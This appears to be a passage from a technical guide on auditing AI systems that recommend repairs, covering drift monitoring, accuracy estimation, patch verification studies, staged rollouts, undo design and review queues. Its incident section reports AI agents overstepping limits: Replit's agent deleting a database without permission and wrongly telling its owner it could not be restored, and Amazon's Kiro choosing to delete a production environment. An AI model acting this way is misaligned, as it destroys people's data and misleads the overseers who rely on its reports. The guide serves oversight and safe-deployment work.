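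That speed depends on when the change happens. If the change comes after 100 normal servers, the money will typically have shrunk to about a hundredth of a cent, and the alarm will then take about 140 servers instead of 35. Practical monitors therefore base their bets on recent results, or split the starting money among tests that begin on different days.

The difference between ordinary and betting tests is large in practice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) compared the two for monitoring language models that grade other models' answers, using streams of 1,200 items. When nothing in the stream changed, an ordinary test repeated at every new result raised a false alarm 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on another. The betting test did so 3% of the time, within Li's 10% limit. Farran's monitor, which also avoids a fixed time limit, took much longer to detect a change that affected only some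 kinds of input.

A single overall monitor can miss such local changes. When Li lowered the quality of answers on one topic, a monitor of all topics never detected the change, while separate monitors for each topic often did. A data center could similarly keep one monitor for each type of machine and symptom. With 20 monitors, each would need to reach 400 dollars instead of 20 dollars to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. In the example, reaching 400 dollars would take about 70 servers of the affected type instead of 35.

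The comparison sample should also stay fixed. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that many sequential tests add each new case to their comparison sample. After a change, the sample therefore takes in altered cases, so later altered cases look less and less unusual.

Many changes in the inputs are harmless, so an auditor should monitor results directly wherever they arrive quickly enough. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) does this by testing whether a model's average loss has risen well above its normal level.

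### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

When results are slow to arrive, an auditor can try to estimate the system's accuracy without them. The simplest estimate is the system's average confidence. If the system is 90% confident in 60 recommendations and 60% confident in 40, the estimate is 78%. This is correct if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that recommendations made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves this separately for each answer a classifier can give, but notes that calibration on old data may not hold when the cases change.

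The method fails worst under concept drift. In the supplier example, the system might stay 90% confident in 60 reseats that no longer work, so the estimate would remain at 78% while the true accuracy fell to 24%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives the same warning about risk models. Confident errors also make it harder to choose cases for human review, as Tao and Jiang (2026) found in *PAIRAUDIT* with new kinds of computer attack.

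Neural networks also tend to be overconfident from the start. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities. With raw scores of 2 and 0 for two possible answers, the confidence is 88% at *T* = 1 and 73% at *T* = 2. The auditor picks the *T* that makes average confidence equal accuracy on old cases with known answers.

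One value of *T* for all answers can still leave the system too sure of common faults and not sure enough of rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, therefore calibrated each class separately and combined several measures of confidence in a tool called MOVAL. They tested it on three image-classification tasks with 197 kinds of change, mostly artificial distortions. The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points:

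| Estimated measure | Best existing method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| Sensitivity (share of a class found) | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Precision (share of positive answers that are right) | 27.32 | 24.10 |
| F1 (sensitivity and precision combined) | 20.63 | 14.81 |

An estimate that is off by 3 points can reveal a fall in accuracy from 94% to 72%, but not one from 94% to 92%. The estimates for individual classes, in the other rows, are far less accurate, though an auditor usually wants to know which faults the system now gets wrong. The estimates are also poor when rare classes become common. On test images from only the two rarest classes of one dataset, separate calibration reduced the average error from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still too large to be useful. Li and colleagues chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, so results on a new task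 could be worse.

Another approach uses the old cases, whose right answers are known, and gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones. The weights come from the classifier that distinguishes old cases from new ones. If it gives an old case an 80% chance of being new, that case gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. This resembles propensity weighting, but adjusts for a change in cases instead of actions. It assumes that the right answer for each set of recorded facts has not changed, and that the old records include cases like the new ones.

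A method called optimal transport makes the opposite assumption. It pairs new cases with old ones and uses the old answers, which is correct if the cases are the same and only their recorded values have changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, compared the two methods on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. In one test, more of the customers were people who listened little. In another, a simulated database fault set half of the customers' recorded listening to zero. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

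| What changed | Assuming no change | Weighting old cases | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds but does worse than no correction when it doesn't. When both things changed, leaving the old score uncorrected worked best. The shift tests can't show what changed, so an auditor has to find that out some other way before choosing a method.

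Leest and colleagues suggest getting the answer from the software that prepares the data, which can log failed database lookups and version changes. The auditor then reproduces the fault in old cases with known answers, weights those cases using only unaffected readings, and runs the model on them. Running the model again without the fault shows how much repairing the data would help. In the server example, an auditor could add the new prefix to old error messages and measure how many recommendations become wrong. On real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates. Most of those tests assumed that the auditor had already identified the fault in the data.

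A second model can provide a further check. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that performance estimates based only on the tested model's outputs become unreliable after the data shift, and adds evidence from a separate, general-purpose model. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

Collecting a few real answers is often better. If experts check a random sample of 100 new recommendations and find about 90% right, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is close to MOVAL's average error. The sample also reveals concept drift.

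### Changed cases or changed labels

Scores on recent cases may fall because the system has become worse, or because the people who label the cases have become less careful or adopted a new standard. An auditor can tell these explanations apart with a fixed set of old cases, such as a golden set. Every week, the labelers label some of these cases again, mixed in with new ones, without knowing which are which, and the AI system is rerun on the same old cases.

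| Labelers' answers on the fixed set | System's recommendations on the fixed set | Likely reason for the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | The labeling has changed |
| Unchanged | Changed | Someone has changed the system |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The new cases are different |

If the labels come from a stress test, the operator can do the same with a few spare servers, some healthy and some with known faults. A healthy server that starts failing the test, or a faulty one that starts passing it, suggests that the test has changed.

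*Who Drifted* measured how well this works when a language model does the labeling. Li had the model repeatedly regrade a fixed set of answers that people had already scored. With 200 fixed answers and one regraded after every five items, the method detected the switch to a newer model in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 answers and one regraded after every 20 items, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

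Too few checks can also lead the method to identify the wrong cause. When the grading model suddenly became much stricter, scores fell and the main monitor raised its alarm before the small fixed set had provided enough evidence. In 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, the method then wrongly attributed the drop to the system under test. With the larger fixed set, it never made this error on that dataset.

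Detection was also slow, typically taking about 500 items to notice the newer model on the first dataset, even with the larger set. That is more than twice the number of H100 repair windows in Google's live trial. Human labelers may behave differently from language models because they can remember old cases. The right answers can also change, for instance when a manufacturer issues new repair guidelines, and experts must then recheck the fixed set.

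### How recommendations change the records

A deployed system also changes the cases that auditors later use to judge it. If it always recommends a swap for a certain error and technicians always follow the advice, the propensity of a reseat for that error falls to zero. If reseating later became the better repair, auditors could not tell from the new records.

A propensity threshold can make this permanent. Suppose technicians cleaned the contacts in 20 of 1,000 old cases, or 2%, and the threshold is 1%. The system recommends other repairs, technicians follow it in the next 2,000 cases, and nobody cleans any contacts. The share is now 20 in 3,000, or 0.7%, so the system can no longer recommend cleaning, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether it works.

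The usual remedy is to choose at random among acceptable repairs in a small share of cases. Suppose a data center handles 10,000 servers a year with a certain error, swaps work 70% of the time and reseats 50%. Reseating at random in some of these cases has a price:

| Share reseated at random | Reseats per year | Extra failed repairs | Approximate 95% margin for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
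| 1% | 100 | 20 | ± 10 points |
| 5% | 500 | 100 | ± 4 points |

Each extra failure requires another round of testing and repair, although a successful reseat saves the cost of a module. An operator could reduce these failures by randomizing only where the system rates two repairs as almost equal, but the record would then contain no evidence about cases where the system is confident and wrong.

Another option is to keep some machines under the old rules, as Google did during its live trial. If HardwareDx cuts repair time by 16.1%, a machine under the old rules takes about 19% longer to repair than one under HardwareDx. The operator also has to maintain the old rules. Google has many hundreds of them, and Wen and colleagues say these rules receive more engineering effort than HardwareDx.

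Preventive repairs distort the record in a different way, because a successful one looks like a false alarm. Suppose a system recommends replacing 100 memory modules with rising error counts, and 60 of them would have failed within a month. If technicians replace all 100 and no server fails, an auditor who counts failures after each warning will count all 100 warnings as false alarms. A model trained on the new records may then treat rising error counts as harmless and stop recommending replacements, and the failures will return.

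To measure the benefit, the operator can leave a random ten of the 100 modules in place. On average, six of them would fail, which would show that the warnings were mostly right, but the system could have prevented those failures. Where failures in customers' machines are unacceptable, technicians can instead replace every module and run the old ones on a test bench for a month.

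## Testing a fix before and while it is applied

Monitoring shows how well recommendations work on average. To test a single fix, an auditor can often run it in a copy of the broken system, even if nobody has tried it before. Software patches are the main case, because a program is easy to copy and to break again.

### Running the fix in a copy

An execution test has four steps:

1. Reproduce the fault in the copy, with a test that fails because of it.
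2. Apply the fix and run the test again. It should now pass.
3. Rerun the tests that passed before the fix, to check for regressions.
4. Remove the fix and check that the fault comes back.

A passing test after the fix is evidence that the fix works only if the fault appeared in the test copy beforehand. Removing the fix to see whether the fault returns helps check that the fault didn't go away for another reason, such as a restart during installation.

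A fix for an intermittent fault needs repeated test runs. If the fault appears in 20% of runs, a useless fix has an 80% chance of a clean first run. It takes 14 runs for the chance that all of them are clean to fall below 5%, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4.4%.

The copy may also lack the conditions that cause the fault. The retry fault that Clark and colleagues planted in a hotel-booking application occurred only under heavy traffic, so any patch would seem to fix it in an idle copy. A fault that only one odd customer record triggers will not appear in a copy filled with invented records.

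### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Developers' tests rarely cover everything a patch can affect. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran more demanding tests on patches that three AI repair tools had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had all passed the benchmark's own tests.

The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed during the original repair. Wang and colleagues began by running every test file in each project, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. This lowered the tools' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. An auditor can repeat this check, which requires only computing time.

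The researchers also had a language model compare each AI patch with the developers' own and write tests that one would pass and the other would fail. These tests showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' versions. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong (95% interval about 18% to 39%). They estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which had inflated success rates by just over 6 percentage points.

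One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When automatic evaluation was off, a faulty check rejected ordinary coordinates as imaginary, so SymPy could not create a point from them. The developers corrected the check. The AI tool's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy would also accept coordinates that were imaginary. The patch passed the benchmark's tests because none of them used an imaginary coordinate.

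This method needs a correct patch for comparison, which an auditor of a new fault doesn't have. The auditor can still compare the program's behavior before and after the fix and ask whether each difference was intended.

### Patches that maintainers would refuse

A patch can fix the fault and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, measured how often this happens. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. Most of the patches had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

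The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the AI results by this figure to allow for inconsistent reviewing. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automated tests, and the models' average score was 24 points lower in the maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

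The gap is too large to be chance, but its exact size depends on those 47 human patches. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score could be from 42% to 62%.

Maintainers refused some patches over style, which matters less to an auditor than whether the fix works. They refused others because the patch broke different code or failed to solve the original problem, although it had passed the tests. Unlike human developers, the models had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

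Newer models solve more problems, but their patches may not be better in other ways. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier and a later model from each of two developers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 of 300 problems, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. On the 71 problems that both solved, Opus 4.6's patches were not consistently better on code-analysis warnings, maintainability, processing time or memory use. The results for DeepSeek's models were similar. But METR's maintainers saw code quality improve between some Claude models, so maintainers may notice improvements that the automated measures don't detect.

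An auditor can turn some of the maintainers' requirements into tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contributor to Pydantic, a data-checking library, who added a requested feature by changing a public format. A reviewer objected that this would break programs written for the old format and suggested adding a new parameter instead. Separate tests can check that the feature works and that the old format still works.

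He and colleagues used such comments to build 303 repair tasks in 75 projects. Each task had separate tests for the fault and for the extra requirement. Agents running on four language models produced 644 repairs that passed the tests for the fault. Of these, 221 (34%) broke the extra requirement, even though the task had stated it.

Ordinary repairs probably break such requirements less often, because the researchers kept a task only if someone could fix the fault and still violate the requirement. Language models also wrote much of the material. The two-test design is still useful. For a server, the first test could be the usual stress test and the second a check that the customer's files are still on the disk. A server that had been erased and reinstalled might pass the first test and fail the second.

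### Edits the fix doesn't need

Undoing a fix one part at a time can show whether it is larger than necessary. If technicians replaced a module and a cable together, they could put the old cable back and repeat the stress test. If the server passed again, that would suggest it never needed the new cable.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested whether each part of a software fix was needed. They took 6,728 successful patches that GitHub's Copilot agent had written for SWE-bench Verified using 18 models, reversed each block of changed code in turn, and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, a patch still passed without 11% of its code blocks.

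Reviewers can't ignore these blocks. The researchers tested some of them further, and 89% of those changed what the program did. Some raised or suppressed an error on inputs that the benchmark didn't include.

Developers' patches were slightly worse by the same measure, with about 14% of blocks unneeded. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it changed behavior in the same way as the developers' patch, the developers did better by 4.5 points. This second measure favors developers because their patch is the reference, so the study doesn't settle whether AI agents write more unneeded code than people do.

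The median AI model's patches changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' patches, but many of the added lines were tests, which were often useful. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the benchmark's tests caught 77% and the agents' tests caught 68%, including about a fifth of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed.

Removing unneeded code automatically is risky. Goel and colleagues deleted every block whose removal left the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests passing. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11% of the patches stopped solving the problem. Asking the models to justify each edit removed only 36% of the unneeded code and broke 1.8% of the patches. Marking doubtful blocks for a reviewer is safer than deleting them.

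Testing one block at a time can also mislead. If a patch checks for the same error in two places, each check looks unneeded when tested alone, but deleting both would bring the fault back. The study has no human judgments of which blocks a reviewer would want removed. Its researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

### AI reviewers

Some teams have a second AI model review each patch before applying it. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three of Anthropic's models as reviewers of 90 AI-written patches to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, based mostly on a tougher set of tests.

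Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. It could read the code and run its own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| | Medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
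| | High | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| | Medium | 33 | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| | High | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| | Medium | 35 | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| | High | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Opus, the largest of the three models, caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, at about 41 cents for each additional patch. At high effort it caught one more, for $2.30. The smaller models gained more from moving from medium to high effort, and Haiku at high effort caught nearly as many wrong patches as Opus at medium for about a twelfth of the cost.

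Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. At that rate, 83% of the passing patches would be correct without a reviewer, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepted at medium effort.

Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. An operator who reads only the verdict will miss these warnings, so a patch should be held whenever a review names a defect, even if the review accepts the patch.

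The reviewers may have been right to accept some of these patches, because 32 of the 55 counted as wrong failed a test of behavior that the fault report may not have required. Without those 32, too few patches remained to show that more effort helped. In the six cases where the report clearly required the tested behavior, Opus accepted only one wrong patch at medium effort.

Opus also remembered many of the official fixes from its training. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it could recall the official fix completely, compared with 27% when it could recall only part of it. It may have accepted patches that resembled the fix it remembered, or the faults whose fixes it fully recalled may have been harder. Results could differ for private code, which the model can't have seen.

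The study isn't independent of what it tested. Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis programs, calculated the statistics, drafted the paper and judged which tests went beyond the fault report. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI model review code before the code is added, and Zhang also belongs to the project. The researchers registered the Opus part of the study in advance and published most of the data. They corrected 11 of the 90 labels after seeing the reviews, but their main conclusions were the same with the original labels.

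### Putting the fix into use in stages

A fix that works in a copy can still fail on real machines, so operators often apply it to a few servers first and add more if nothing goes wrong. The first stages limit the damage but reveal only common problems. If a patch makes one server in 200 crash, the chance of seeing at least one crash is 5% with 10 patched servers, 39% with 100 and 95% with 600. Stopping at 600 would mean about three crashes, compared with about 100 if the patch went to a whole fleet of 20,000.

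The first servers to get the patch should include every main type of hardware and workload, because testing it on ten identical machines gives little evidence about how it will affect the rest. Each stage also has to last long enough for slow problems to appear, since a patch that gradually uses up memory may look harmless for days.

The operator should set the stopping rule before starting, when nobody has a reason to explain away bad results. Suppose 100 servers have the patch and 100 similar ones don't, and the operator will stop if patched servers account for at least eight of the first ten crashes. A harmless patch would trigger this rule about 5% of the time, and one that tripled the crash rate would do so only 53% of the time. If seven crashes were enough, the figures would be 17% and 78%. A mistaken stop usually only delays the patch, so the seven-crash rule may be better, unless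 the patch closes a security hole that attackers are already using.

After the rollout, the operator still has to check whether the original fault is gone. If it used to appear at random about once a week, there is a 37% chance of a week without the fault even if the fix did nothing. The chance of three such weeks in a row is 5%.

A fault can return with different symptoms after a repair. A failing memory module might first cause memory errors and later a slow link, so a search for more memory errors would miss the second failure. It is safer to count every new failure on a repaired machine within, say, 30 days and compare the rate with that of similar machines that got a different repair.

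### Undoing a step that makes things worse

An AI agent that repairs a cloud service can make one change at a time, measure the result and reverse the change if the service gets worse. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes enforcing this by requiring the agent to submit each repair as an ordered list of actions, with the conditions that must hold when the repair takes effect. An action without a ready-made inverse needs an explicit remedy, so an instruction to drain traffic from a server must come with one to restore it. The software logs each completed action so that it can finish reversing a repair even after a crash.

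The design doesn't isolate a half-finished repair, so other systems can react to it before it is reversed. *Rebooting Microreboot* also warns that a reversible action can do harm before anyone reverses it.

It is hard to tell whether a step has made things worse. In the hotel-booking example, cutting off traffic for a minute would make more requests fail, but it might also end the overload. An agent that reversed every step after ten seconds of extra failures would bring the overload back. The operator should therefore set, for each type of action, how long the agent waits before reversing it and how much temporary harm to accept. The agent also shouldn't reverse a step just because nothing improved, since some faults need two repairs before there is any improvement.

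Saving the earlier state takes time. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that a system for reversing an agent's file changes slowed the agent by 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. That short delay is worth accepting for work on a production database.

An undo procedure can fail like any other fix, so it needs its own test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends saving software versions, settings and data formats along with the agent's earlier instructions, and testing the whole recovery. A small experiment in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) supports keeping a copy of the old instructions. Putting them back restored an agent's behavior to within 5 percentage points of its original level. When the researchers hid the old instructions and had a model write an undo procedure, none of three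 attempts restored the behavior. The comparison is rough, because the three attempts were much alike and the two tests used different tasks.

Benchmark scores usually don't show whether an agent's wrong action could be traced and undone. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), two common benchmarks check whether an action was right but don't test for this.

Undoing a change is harder when other people have done later work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports experiments in which restoring a saved copy of a file also erased edits that a colleague had made since. Restoring the file only if nobody has edited it since avoids this, as does merging the two versions, although the merge couldn't resolve edits to the same passage. Later work can also be lost in a database. If an agent creates a table and a colleague adds a row, deleting the table returns the database to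 exactly how it looked at the start but also deletes the colleague's row.

### Actions that can't be undone

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring a system exactly:

- Someone has saved the full earlier state.
- Whoever has to undo the action can put that state back without needing another person's permission or help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

Deleting data without a backup fails the first condition. Publishing a customer's records fails the third, because taking the page down doesn't make readers forget the records. *UndoBench* (2026) lists an urgent call to an on-call engineer as irreversible.

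For many other actions, the best remedy is compensation, a second action that offsets the first. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that starts virtual machines or makes a payment by mistake. Someone can shut down the machines or request a refund, but the provider may still charge for the hours the machines ran.

Classifying actions in advance is useful but error-prone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with an AI model's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the originals. Some disagreements were about whether to count side effects, such as a notification that somebody outside might read.

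An agent can also be wrong about whether its action can be undone. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted an entrepreneur's database without permission and told him that nobody could restore it. Replit said it later reversed the deletion from saved checkpoints, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*. A consultant quoted in the article recommends leaving critical steps to a fixed script, which can save the original state, or the exact operation that restores it, in an "undo file". The operator then doesn't have to rely on the agent to know whether a step can be undone.

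### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's AI tools had caused an outage at AWS, the company's cloud business. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters summarized the report, writing that engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, adds that the account came from four people familiar with the matter, that nobody intervened while Kiro made the changes, and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

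Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. In its reply, Amazon explained why Kiro was able to make the change and didn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Outsiders can't settle the details because Amazon's review was internal, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*.

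A limit on permissions was the check that most clearly applied. If Kiro's role had not allowed it to delete a production environment, the decision to delete one would have done no harm, whether a person or a model made it. A second person's approval could also have stopped the deletion, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Rehearsing the deletion in a copy of the environment might have shown how long it took to rebuild. Testing the rebuilt environment would have come too late, because it can pass every test after 13 hours offline.

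## Choosing which recommendations people review

Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems, but few operators could have an expert check every repair an AI system recommends. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a week and experts have time to review 100, the choice of those 100 determines which errors they can catch.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, *L* the loss a reviewer could prevent by catching the error, and *c* the cost of the review. Accepting the recommendation unchecked costs *pL* on average. If reviewers catch every error, checking it costs only *c*, so a review is worthwhile when

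*pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this the standard cost-loss model. *L* includes only avoidable losses, so it excludes the test that has to follow the correct repair.

Suppose a review takes $50 of an expert's time. A needless reboot wastes $100, mostly on another round of testing, and a needless motherboard swap wastes $5,000. With invented error rates, a week's recommendations might look like this:

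| Recommendation | Number | Chance of error | Avoidable loss | Expected loss | Review if chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot | 700 | 30% | $100 | $30 | 50% |
| Reseat a module | 250 | 20% | $300 | $60 | 17% |
| Swap the motherboard | 50 | 3% | $5,000 | $150 | 1% |

A motherboard swap is worth a $50 review but a reboot isn't, even though the system is wrong about reboots ten times as often. Experts with time for 100 reviews should check all 50 swaps and then 50 of the reseats. They would find about 11 or 12 errors and save $10,500. Checking 100 reboots instead would find about 30 errors but save only $3,000.

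A single confidence threshold for all actions can't produce this result, which is a reason to set a separate one for each repair, as Facebook did. The live version of HardwareDx instead used a fault threshold of 0.5 for every part, regardless of the next step in the part's repair plan. A 51% fault estimate could therefore lead to a reseat after a processor's first failure and a new motherboard after its third. An operator could keep that rule for choosing repairs and set a stricter threshold for reviewing the expensive ones.

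The same action can also need two review thresholds, depending on what the system predicts. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a program that predicts when the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. Under these assumptions, an expert should check a prediction of "safe" if its chance of error is above 1%, but a warning only if its chance of error is above 33%. A repair system's "no action" similarly needs its own threshold, because leaving a failing module in place can cost more than replacing a sound one.

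Reviewers make mistakes too. If a recommendation still has a chance *r* of being wrong after review, the rule becomes

(*p* − *r*)*L* > *c*

as derived in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). With *r* at 1%, the threshold for a motherboard swap rises from 1% to 2%. With *r* at 3%, reviewing the swaps in the table would prevent no losses at all. Reviewers have to be more accurate than the system on the cases they receive, which are not necessarily typical. In the river study, reviews improved overall accuracy only if the reviewer was right more than about 93% of the time.

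### Errors that reviewers can correct

The rule assumes that a reviewer who sees an error can do something about it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims to test how much this matters. Half of the answers were wrong, and reviewers could check 144. One ranking used only the estimated risk of error. Another multiplied that risk by estimates of how easily someone could correct the error and how serious it was.

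Both rankings filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but the evidence supplied a definite correction for only about 43 of the answers chosen by risk, compared with 102 of those chosen by the combined score. However, the combined score left more of the serious errors unreviewed. In one run it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim, which were the hardest kind to correct.

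Park and colleagues planted the errors and set the ratings for each type of error themselves, so the size of the difference may not carry over to real work. They also gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer without correcting it. That would be a serious omission for repairs, since an expert who doubts a motherboard swap can put it on hold and prevent the loss, even without knowing the right repair.

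### Probabilities that are too confident

The review rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that the claimed error rates match the real ones. Suppose the system claims a 0.5% chance of error for the motherboard swaps in the table, while the real figure is still 3%. Their expected loss then appears to be $25 instead of $150. That is below the $50 cost of a review and the $30 expected loss for a reboot, so the swaps drop from the front of the queue to the back. Skipping their reviews costs an average of $100 more per swap than doing them, or $5,000 a week in total. If the system overstates the chance of error, people waste time reviewing actions that don't need it.

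To check calibration, an auditor groups past recommendations by their claimed chance of error and counts how many were wrong:

| Claimed chance of error | Recommendations | Wrong | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 10% | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| 40% | 200 | 70 | 35% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the claimed and actual rates, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5, or 3.1 percentage points. The largest gap is in the bottom row, but the gap in the top row does more harm to the review rule, because errors there are four times as common as claimed and the review thresholds for expensive actions fall in that range.

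A system can have a calibration error of zero without being useful. Of these 1,000 recommendations, 126 were wrong, so a system that gave each one a 12.6% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated, but reviewers couldn't tell which ones to check. This weakness shows up in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the result (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better, and the system that always gives 12.6% scores 0.110, compared with 0.097 for the one in the table.

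The Brier score also depends on how common the event is. Wen and colleagues report a score of 0.0062 for HardwareDx's predictions of actions and test results. A model that gave every case a probability of about 0.6% would get the same score if the event happened in about 0.6% of cases. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the event happened, so the score is hard to interpret.

Checking a threshold of 1% takes a lot of data, because 300 recommendations at that level should contain only three errors. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem in the river study, where they trained a model to estimate the chance of error from several signals, using 1,195 days of which about 98 contained errors. The model ranked errors slightly better than the prediction program's own confidence did, but it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%, and the total cost of reviews and errors was 36% higher.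 The trained model had the lower total cost for only six of the 12 prediction programs. An auditor should therefore compare review methods by total cost, since ranking errors better doesn't guarantee a lower cost.

### Errors the system is sure about

Many operators review the cases the system is least sure about. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that for yes-or-no decisions, reviewing the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5 gives the largest number of correct decisions for a fixed budget. This result assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that all errors are equally serious.

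Suppose a system recommends 250 reseats, with 60% confidence in 50 of them and 95% in the other 200. Experts review the 50 and find 20 errors, as expected at 60% confidence. The other 200 should contain about ten errors, but after a change of supplier like the one in the earlier example, they contain 80. The experts have found only 20 of the 100 errors, and nothing in their results suggests that the other 80 exist.

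One response is to review every case that looks unlike the old records, using the shift tests described earlier. Those tests can miss a change of supplier or select too many cases. When Yu and colleagues applied such a filter to ten other river stations, it flagged every day. Reviewing every day was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

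### Testing a different queue with PairAudit

Tao and Jiang designed PairAudit for software that labels network activity as benign or as an attack. Such a detector can confidently label a new kind of attack as benign. PairAudit starts with the usual uncertainty queue and spends part of the review budget on finding out whether a different queue would correct more errors. With a budget of 1,000 reviews, it works like this:

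1. Rank all cases by the detector's uncertainty. The 1,000 least certain cases form the uncertainty queue.
2. Give every case a second score for how unusual its prediction is, considering its own features and the predictions for its neighbors in the network. A shared server that connects to many infected machines may be perfectly normal, for example, so that pattern shouldn't score highly for a server. The 333 highest-ranked cases outside the queue become candidates to replace the 333 lowest-ranked cases inside it.
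3. Pair each candidate with a case it might replace, choose 25 pairs at random, and have experts review both cases in each. The candidate wins if the detector was wrong only about the candidate, and the queued case wins if the detector was wrong only about that one. Anything else is a tie.
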